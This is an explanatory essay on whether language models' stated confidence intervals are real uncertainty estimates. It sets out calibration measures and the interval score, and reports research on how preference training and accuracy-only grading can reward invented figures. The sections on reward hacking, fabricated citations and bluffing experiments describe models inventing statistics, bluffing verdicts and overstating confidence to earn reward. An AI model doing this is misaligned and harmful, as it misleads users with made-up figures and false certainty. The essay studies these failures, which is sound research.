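# Are a Language Model's Stated Confidence Intervals Real Uncertainty Estimates?

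## What a stated interval claims and where its numbers can come from

Large language models often put a range around a number, as in "the treatment cuts deaths by 23% (95% CI 14–31%)". A confidence interval (CI) shows how far an estimate may be off because it rests on a limited sample. In a medical journal, researchers calculate this range from deaths counted in at least one study. A language model can write the same range without a study or a calculation. The range may still be a sensible estimate, or it may be worthless.

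A stated interval is a lower and an upper bound that a model writes in its answer, with or without a confidence level such as 95%. It differs from a stated confidence, which is a number or phrase for how likely an answer is to be right, such as "I am 80% sure". Most experiments study stated confidence in short answers, which are easy to mark right or wrong, and their findings may not hold for stated intervals.

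### Four possible origins

The model may have copied the figures from a published trial, or from a meta-analysis that pools several trials, which reported 23% with bounds of 14% and 31%. It could have found them in a document in the conversation or learned them from its training data. The interval then expresses real uncertainty, but about the published estimate and not the model's own uncertainty.

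The model may instead have computed the interval from data. Suppose a user uploads the records of a trial in which 500 of 5,000 treated patients died, compared with 650 of 5,000 untreated patients. The risk of death is 10% with the treatment and 13% without it, a ratio of 0.77, or a 23% reduction. The usual formula works on the logarithm of that ratio, whose standard error is √(1/500 − 1/5,000 + 1/650 − 1/5,000), or about 0.056. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side and converting back gives ratios from 0.69 to 0.86, or reductions from 14% to 31%. With half as many patients and half as many deaths, the estimate would still be 23%, but the interval would widen to 10–34%.

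The numbers may also come from the model's own judgement, as a rough range based on what it has learned about the subject. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) give an example in *QuantSightBench*, a benchmark of numerical forecasts. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered about 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which the prompt had not requested. The model could have produced those bounds without taking them from a published table or calculating them with a formula.

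Finally, the model may produce the numbers only to complete a familiar format. Medical prose usually reports an effect size with a confidence interval in a standard form, and a model that has learned the form can fill it with plausible digits. Preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer, may strengthen this tendency.

An interval can also be partly real, for example when a model gives a real estimate from a half-remembered trial but invents the bounds. The printed sentence is the same in every case. Its wording makes it an attributed statistic, which is a figure presented as the result of a study, dataset or calculation. That wording is not evidence that any of these exists.

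### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines an X% confidence interval as the output of a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has an X% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, described a researcher who collects data, computes a lower and an upper bound from them by a specified rule, and then states that the unknown quantity lies between the two. The 95% in "95% CI" is how often the rule should make that statement true over the long run. It is not the probability that the true effect lies between 14% and 31%. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, reading it that way is one of the most common misinterpretations of confidence intervals.

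Morey and colleagues use a lost submarine to show that, once the data are known, a 50% confidence interval can be much more or less than 50% likely to contain the true value. The submarine is 10 metres long with a hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and rescuers have to work out from them where the hatch is. The stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval, because half the time the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch. But if they surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite sides, so the 50% interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, the 50% interval contains the hatch only about 5% of the time.

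A credible interval does allow the reading that most people want. A probability distribution describes what someone believes about the unknown quantity after seeing the evidence, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of that distribution. If the rescuers regard every position of the hatch as equally likely beforehand, bubbles at 0.5 and 9.5 metres leave only the positions between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and the middle half of these, from 4.75 to 5.25, is a 50% credible interval. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres leave a much wider range of positions, and the 50% credible interval is wider too, from about −1.1 to 3.6. Calculating a credible interval requires a prior belief, which the data alone cannot supply.

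A prediction interval gives a range for a future observation. Rolling a die many times gives a close estimate of the average roll, 3.5, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6. In the treatment example, when trials of the drug disagree, the confidence interval from a meta-analysis is for the average effect. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* describes a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study under similar conditions. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the drug would often need the prediction interval, which can be much wider than 14–31%.

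A model that has neither data nor a source cannot take Neyman's first step, because it has no sample and so no long run of repeated samples for the 95% to describe. It can at most offer a judgement, and a judgement with a percentage attached is a credible interval or a prediction interval under the wrong name. Researchers do, reasonably, treat the model itself as a procedure by asking it, say, a thousand questions and counting how many of its intervals contain the truth. But the resulting frequency holds over the mixture of questions they chose. It is weak evidence about the interval for any one treatment, just as the 50% in the submarine example is weak evidence about the interval from two bubbles half a metre apart.

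There is also a philosophical doubt about calling the range a judgement at all. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether models have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in a proposition. They find it at least plausible that models do, though the evidence is inconclusive, and add that experimental techniques for measuring credences may not track them even if they exist. Most of the tests described below don't require an answer to this question.

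### How a model writes a number

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or short groups of digits. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A model writing the treatment sentence therefore writes "23%" first, then the lower bound, then the upper bound.

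The model generates a stated confidence in the same way, as more text. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the probability of generating a confidence value c as π(c | x, r, a), where x is the question, r is the reasoning and a is the answer that precede it. The stated confidence can depend on anything the network has computed up to that point, including how uncertain the answer was, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that it will.

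Another candidate for the model's uncertainty is its answer distribution, the probabilities it gives to the different answers it could produce. If the software samples an answer to the treatment question a hundred times and gets 23% ninety times, the distribution is narrow; it is wide if the answers scatter from 5% to 60%. The model could print "14–31%" in either case.

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can build an interval from them without asking the model for one. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) does this for Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The model answers with a single whole number, the exponent, and the method takes the probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token and rescales them to sum to one. It then adds candidates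 to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes the target, for instance 90%. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest number in the set. The paper's alternative method asks the model the same question many times and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers.

Neither route shows the answer distribution perfectly. The commercial interfaces they used returned at most a short list of top candidates, and the result depends on the prompt's length and on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software samples from them. A long number such as 4,760,000 usually takes several tokens, so the first token alone does not determine its value, and repeated sampling is then the practical choice. More importantly, an answer distribution can be narrow and wrong, as when a model repeats the same popular misconception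 in all of a hundred samples.

### Four tests of a genuine interval

People who ask whether a stated interval is "real" may have any of four things in mind, and each calls for a different experiment.

A model's stated intervals may be calibrated, meaning that among many intervals with a nominal level (the stated confidence) of 90%, about 90% contain the true value. We can test this by comparing the intervals with the true values, without knowing how the model produced the numbers.

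The interval may depend on the question and the evidence. In the trial above, halving the number of patients should widen the interval from 14–31% to about 10–34%. A model that gives the same interval for both datasets has not used the data. The bounds also should not shift when only the wording changes.

The interval may match the model's own answer distribution. To test this, the experimenter asks the model the same question many times and compares the spread of its answers with the stated bounds, without using the true value. Researchers call this agreement "faithfulness", a term that also covers agreement with an uncertainty signal inside the network.

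The most demanding test is whether some internal signal of uncertainty causes the bounds. A correlation between the signal and the width of the interval doesn't show this, because both might result from a surface feature of the question, such as an obscure name. The experimenter has to alter the signal inside the network and see whether the stated bounds change with it.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a silly procedure for locating the submarine's hatch. If the first bubble lies further along than the second, the interval is the entire ocean; otherwise it is a single point under the rescue boat. Exactly half of these intervals contain the hatch, so the procedure has 50% coverage, even though its intervals give no information about where the hatch is.

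Actual models can fail in the opposite way, giving intervals that widen on harder questions but are still too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, with a tool for searching news articles. Every model tended to give relatively wider intervals on the questions where its central guess was further off. But none reached 90% coverage, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. For the model with the popular misconception, a tight interval around its false answer would match its answer distribution but miss the truth.

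Internal coherence is the easiest thing for a reader to check, but it is not one of the four tests. In "23% (95% CI 14–31%)", the estimate lies between the bounds and the digits look unrounded. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for risk ratios, 23% is also almost exactly midway between 14% and 31%, as expected. Well-formed medical prose has these features, and a system trained on a great deal of it can reproduce them even when no trial produced the numbers. So although incoherent bounds show that something has gone wrong, coherence doesn't rule out any of the four origins.

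### Coverage, calibration error and AUROC

Coverage is the simplest of the measures. For N questions with true values y and stated bounds l and u,

coverage = (number of questions with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N.

Calibration is the broader idea that stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the example of weather forecasts, which are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. For intervals that all claim 90%, checking calibration just means comparing their coverage with 90%.

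Stated confidence comes in many values, so researchers usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other two terms are the share of correct answers and the average stated confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it states 70% and gets 28 right, which is exactly 70%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

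This measure has a well-known flaw. The model in the example was right 73 times out of 100, so its ECE would have been zero if it had stated 73% every time. Wang and colleagues point out that such a constant gives correct and incorrect answers identical scores, and *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, includes the same caution. A constant score doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

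AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is random, and 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. With ties counting half, the model in the example scores 0.53, barely better than chance, despite an ECE that many would find acceptable.

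The two measures can also give different results in practice. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a small model that answers questions about images gave almost the same stated confidence every time. On clean images, the usual calibration plot could not distinguish that stated confidence from a confidence signal taken from inside the model, even though their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92, respectively. Near-constant values also appear in other models. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three text models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence was also concentrated at high values among the wrong answers.

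Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, give the clearest case of stated confidence passing one test of a real uncertainty estimate and failing another. They used five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family to compare stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On the 842 test questions for which they had all the signals, stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070) because its values clustered near the models' average accuracy. But sampling agreement had about twice the resolution, a measure of how well a signal sorts answers into more and less accurate groups. Stated confidence also hardly correlated with either the sampled answers or a signal from inside the model (a pooled rank correlation of 0.09).

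That low error is also partly due to the researchers' choices, because they mapped five verbal labels to probabilities and analysed calibrated scores. The result concerns stated confidence in models of at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. It shows that calibration and faithfulness can differ, not that they always do.

ECE and AUROC do not apply directly to intervals. When every interval in a batch is stated at 90% confidence, the confidence values cannot be ranked, so an experimenter has to look at the widths instead, as Qin and Andriushchenko did when they compared width with error.

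### The interval score

Coverage on its own is easy to game, because an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses. The interval score, or Winkler score, closes that loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α,

S = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0).

Lower scores are better. At a 90% level, α is 0.10, so each unit of width adds 1 point to the score and each unit by which the truth falls outside the bounds adds 20.

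These penalties make the score proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Raising the upper bound slightly always adds to the width penalty, but if the truth lies above the bound, it reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times as much. These effects balance on average when the forecaster believes the truth has a 5% chance of lying above the bound. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval is the forecaster's honest 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above.

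If a belief follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, its 90% interval runs from 83.6 to 116.4. The expected score of that interval is about 41, roughly 33 for the width and 8 for misses. The range 95–105 covers only 38% of outcomes, though it looks tidier and more expert. Its expected score is worse, at about 89, with 10 for the width and 79 for misses. An overly cautious range such as 60–140 also scores worse, at 80, even though it almost never misses.

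When the quantities differ greatly in size, a miss on a national budget would far outweigh a miss on a percentage, so Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms before averaging over questions.

Overconfidence shows up reliably only when scores are averaged over a long series of questions with known answers. If the true value in the example is 101, the range 95–105 scores 10 and the honest interval scores 33. If it is 112, the scores are 150 and 33. Under the stated belief, the truth falls inside the narrow range or only just outside it on about 46 questions out of 100, and on those questions the narrow range gets the better (lower) score.

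## Why preference training can reward an invented figure: the theory

In the example above, an overconfident range beat an honest one on almost half of the questions, even though the scorer knew the true value each time. The raters in preference training see one question at a time and often don't know the true value, so they are even less likely to notice overconfidence. Several writers argue that training on these raters' choices teaches models to invent figures.

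### From people's choices to a trained model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard preference-training process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better answer in each pair. Next they fit a reward model to score answers in line with those choices. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

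Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in this form:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r(A) − r(B)) / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Nothing in the data records why a rater chose an answer. If one rater picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks it because it contains numbers, both choices raise its score in the same way.

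In the last stage, developers maximise

average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the version it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two versions' answer probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), developers use this penalty to preserve the model's command of language and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality that the scores stand for.

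This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the ideal trained model by rearranging the objective into a single KL divergence, which is smallest when its two distributions are identical. This model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) uses the same formula to train on the paired answers without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the incentive to invent figures.

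### When inventing a figure pays

Suppose a user asks how much a treatment cuts deaths, and the model has no figure. It can write "23% (95% CI 14–31%)" or admit that it has none. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters penalise such admissions, so training favours what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech indifferent to the truth. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about evaluators who reward answers that merely look logical. Both largely assume the preference. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally models a choice between a fluent falsehood and a truthful reply that may be less fluent. The danger there comes from a reward model that penalises falsehood too little.

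Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, adds that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, and that most training pipelines skip this check because it takes too much effort. The same applies to a statistic attributed to a source.

A short calculation shows how much checking would be enough. Let b be the extra reward for an answer that looks quantified, c the chance that the rater checks it, f the chance that the figure is false, and d the penalty if the rater catches it. The average advantage of inventing over an honest "I have no figure" is

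margin = b − c·f·d.

Suppose b = 0.4, c = 0.1, f = 0.9 and d = 2. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The margin is 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the invented figure wins about 55% of comparisons. Someone reading a sample of the raters' choices could easily miss such a slight preference.

Training can greatly amplify a small reward advantage for inventing a figure. With β = 0.05 and an advantage of 0.22, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's odds of inventing one by exp(0.22/0.05), or about 81. If the starting model invented a figure 10% of the time, the odds would rise from 1:9 to about 9:1, so the trained model would invent one about 90% of the time.

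Inventing a figure no longer earns a higher average reward once c·f·d reaches b, which here happens when raters check about 22% of the answers. The invention rate changes abruptly around that point, and at 30% checking the ideal trained model invents a figure less than 1% of the time. Doubling β, the penalty for drifting, to 0.1 reduces the 90% to about 50%. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution. Averaging the rewards is also a simplification, because a reward model fits the rate at which raters choose each answer. Averaging those rates instead gives a margin of 0.24 and a break-even checking rate of about 25%.

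When only 10% of figures are checked, even one that is certainly false has a margin of 0.20. A figure that the model recalls correctly four times out of five has a margin of 0.36. Both earn more reward than the honest admission, so training does little to make the model distinguish figures it recalls from figures it invents.

The calculation also suggests why preference training could reduce some falsehoods while encouraging others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that RLHF and related methods have reduced hallucinations (plausible false statements) such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many raters can recognise those without looking anything up, so c is high, but few could recognise a false confidence interval from an obscure trial.

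### Raters can see the width but not the coverage

Intervals are harder to check than most claims. If the true effect is 12%, the interval 14–31% has missed it, but sound 95% intervals also miss one time in twenty. If the true effect is 20%, the interval contains it, but the model may still have invented both bounds. A rater could search for the trial that the answer implies, but that takes time and may not settle whether the trial exists. A rater can see the width of a single interval but needs many questions to measure coverage.

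Incomplete checking can distort even a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. Suppose that raters judge exactly as the interval score does at a 90% level, so that the best interval leaves a 1-in-20 chance of a miss on each side. If they look up only half of the true values, the average penalty per unit of miss falls from 20 points to 10, and the best interval leaves a 1-in-10 chance on each side, which makes it an 80% interval with a 90% label. For a belief with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, it narrows from 83.6–116.4 to 87.2–112.8. If the raters look up one value in five, the best interval is 93.3–106.7, which is a 50% interval, and if they look up one in ten, it shrinks to a single point.

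All this assumes that raters care about width, and whether people prefer narrow ranges is a question for psychology. If raters like intervals but don't mind how wide they are, narrow and wide intervals earn the same score. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so training would make intervals more common without making them narrower.

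In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants in three studies to rank estimates by preference. They describe one result again in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997). Participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. Although only the wide range contained the answer, 90% judged the narrow one better.

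Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the range's midpoint to the true value, divided by the range's width. For "140–150" this is 14/10, or 1.4, and for "50–300" it is 16/250, or about 0.06. The narrow range is far less accurate by this measure, but it is much more informative, and most participants preferred it.

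More checking would not necessarily remove this preference, because the participants already knew the answer. In the terms of the earlier calculation, c was 1 and the penalty d for a near miss was still too small. Yaniv and Foster also point out that a forecaster gets credit for being informative as soon as the listener hears the estimate, but gets credit for accuracy only once the facts are known. In preference training, the credit for accuracy may never come, because the rater chooses and moves on to the next pair.

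Later work found a similar conflict in people who produce estimates. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), Ackerman and Goldsmith let respondents choose how precise to make their answers. Those with little knowledge often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, because an answer they could be confident in would have been too vague to be useful. Respondents could avoid this conflict when they were allowed to answer "don't know". A language model can also say that it doesn't know, but only if its training rewards that answer enough.

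These experiments do concern intervals, but ones that people wrote and judged. Comparing two guesses about the United Nations is different from comparing two long medical answers, in which the interval is one detail among many. A rater comparing the medical answers may have a weaker preference for narrow ranges, or may not notice the range at all.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

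Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found an incentive to guess that does not depend on anyone's preferences. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, just as it is for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

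Most of the field's tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues suspect that even there, an honest admission may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. To illustrate guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

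The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained far more and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini was still slightly more accurate, so developers who choose models by accuracy would choose o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores in effect guide the choice of data, architectures and training methods throughout development.

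Training can also use right-or-wrong scoring directly. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning may increase hallucination when it rewards only a correct final answer, because the reward ignores the steps that led there.

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can set its threshold for guessing accordingly.

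*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats right-or-wrong grading and the reward for confident answers as parts of the same problem, but they lead to different predictions. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess scores better than abstaining only if it might be right. A figure with a 90% chance of being false gains an average of 0.1 points over abstaining, and one that is certain to be false gains nothing. A rater who likes numbers and rarely checks them will reward even that figure. A question about a trial that never took place can therefore distinguish the two, because an accurate grader would give no points for any figure, while such a rater might still reward one. The test is imperfect, since Kalai and colleagues note that graders which are themselves language models may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

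The exam argument also explains the "23%" better than the "14–31%". Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". An answer key with a single correct number rewards a bare "23%", and adding a range usually earns nothing extra. A marker who accepted any range containing the truth would encourage very wide ranges, which wouldn't explain a narrow one. So right-or-wrong grading can encourage a model to guess a number, but something else has to account for the interval around it.

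### Rival explanations

Some raters may punish false precision, the opposite of what the rater argument assumes. Yaniv and Foster themselves suggest that people may dislike an error more when it comes with a precise claim. For example, the estimates "120–140" and "130–132" for the 159 members of the United Nations miss by a similar distance, but the first error is about 1.5 times the width of its range and the second is 14 times. If raters react this way, they should prefer the vaguer of two answers that differ only in their figures, and preference training should make invented intervals rarer and wider. This seems plausible for expert raters, who may be suspicious of a neat result from a trial they have never heard of. But a rater who doesn't look up the truth can only punish precision that seems absurd on its face, and "95% CI 14–31%" looks ordinary.

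Models may also learn the habit from human text before any reward is applied. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The later work by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough lower bound on the rate in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The confidence bounds of a minor trial are a similar one-off detail. Supervised fine-tuning may contribute as well. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

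If human text is the main cause, models should already invent intervals before preference training, and should do so most in writing that customarily includes them, such as medical abstracts. Preference training could then add little, because a starting model that invents a figure 90% of the time can only go up by 10 percentage points. The two explanations can also work together, because the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero, but training can amplify a habit the model picked up from medical prose.

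Models may also learn to give narrow intervals from human text. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, the intervals contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median respondent would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider ranges than asking for a best guess "plus or minus" some error. A model that imitates these estimates would be overconfident even if raters did not favor narrow intervals. But published confidence intervals are calculated, so a model that imitates medical papers may give intervals of a different width than one that imitates people's guesses.

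The simplest explanation for an invented figure is that the model cannot retrieve the real one and produces the most plausible substitute. If so, better models and better search tools should reduce invention, whatever the raters reward. Naboulsi designed 900 questions to distinguish this explanation from the reward explanation. Some ask for real but obscure sources, and others ask for sources that don't exist. The model is unlikely to know the answer in either case, so if ignorance alone explains fabrication, it should behave similarly on both. If the reward matters, Naboulsi expects the model to behave differently on the two kinds of question, because their honest answers are different.

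The hardest alternative to rule out is that the model is just following instructions. When a user asks for an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a model trained to follow instructions will supply one. If this is the whole explanation, invented intervals should be common when the prompt asks for them and rare when it doesn't, whereas raters who reward quantified answers should encourage them in both cases. GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" for Montreal's population without being asked, which is slight evidence that instruction-following isn't the whole explanation. But this is a single example, and the range was a judgement rather than an invented finding. Comparing prompts alone may not settle the question, because preference training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a rater who asked for an interval will tend to prefer an answer that has one.

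As Naboulsi points out, proving that the reward causes fabrication requires an experiment that changes the reward during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran such an experiment on a related kind of bluff. They trained small models to judge whether a computer program was correct. A verdict of "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because the reward function could not verify it. A verdict of "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed.

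Their simplest prediction, which resembles the break-even rule for invented figures, is that a model will stay honest if the reward for a verified bug, multiplied by its chance of finding one, exceeds the reward for the unverified verdict. They tested this in seven conditions across logic puzzles, program checking and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs well below the break-even point, but in none above it. Just below that point, some models recovered because training made them better at finding valid answers before bluffing took over.

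In the mathematics condition, models received the unverified reward for "I don't know", and those rewarded too much for it stopped answering problems. Similarly, when the expected reward for "buggy" was three times that for the unverified verdict, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. By analogy, an excessive reward for "I have no figure" could teach a model to withhold figures it knows. These experiments used an automatic checker with known rewards, and the models gave verdicts rather than intervals. They show that an unchecked reward can teach a model to bluff, but how much human raters reward an invented interval still has to be measured.

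## What raters and reward models favour when tested

In the calculation above, inventing a figure is worthwhile because the answer gets an extra reward b for looking quantified. Only tests on real raters and reward models can show whether b exists and how large it is. Of the four closest studies, two concern stated confidence and two concern citations, which resemble attributed statistics, but none measures the reward for an invented interval.

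### Random confidence scores on identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that claim more confidence. They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added an instruction before each prompt to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and a line such as "Confidence: 9" after each answer. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the numbers did not depend on the answers.

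The reward models scored the answers in four comparisons. Without confidence scores, they mostly ranked the better answer above the worse one. They ranked the worse answer higher far more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one. The other two comparisons used two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low one. The models consistently ranked the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of the original pair.

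The two copies differ only in the stated confidence, so that must explain the difference in score. Favouring confidence would be reasonable if the answer were good, but it is a bias when the answer is a rejected one.

The main results are for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) that can also score answers. The other reward models Leng and colleagues tried had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias weakened but did not disappear when they removed the instruction and left only the number.

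The source of the bias is less clear. Ordinary preference data seldom contain confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn it from raters' reactions to such scores. The bias may come partly from the wording of the instruction. The score is meant to express confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the answer, so "Confidence: 2" may resemble an admission that the answer is poor.

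### Changing the reward and watching the stated confidence

A biased reward model matters only if the language model picks up the bias in training. Leng and colleagues tested this with two fixes to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm many developers use for the last stage of RLHF.

The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each training example has four versions: the chosen answer with a high and a low number, and the rejected answer with a high and a low number. The reward model learns by minimising

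L = −average[ log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) + log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)) ],

where R is the score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls when a high number raises the score of a chosen answer, and when a low number raises the score of a rejected one.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is. It strips the confidence score from the answer before scoring it, which gives a score r̂ that the number cannot influence. The reward is then

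r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2 in the main experiments. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.4 if it states 0.2. For an answer that scores 0, the order reverses: a confidence of 0.9 brings −0.8 and a confidence of 0.2 brings 0.6.

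Leng and colleagues applied both repairs to Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used about 20,000 prompts, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. They also ran PPO with the original reward model, once with these requests for confidence and once without. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

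| Test | Before PPO | PPO, no confidence requests | PPO, confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
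| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The most informative comparison is between PPO with confidence requests and PPO-M, because the two runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. PPO-M had the lower error on all six tests, and again on all six with Mistral-7B. This is evidence that the original reward model's bias towards high numbers caused these models to state more confidence than their accuracy justified, though it covers only single confidence scores in small models from 2024.

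On the mathematics test, after PPO with the original reward model and confidence requests, Llama3-8B got 10.46% of the problems right, with an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. The accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1 and the AUROC is 0.5, as they would if training had led the model to state 10 out of 10 on every problem.

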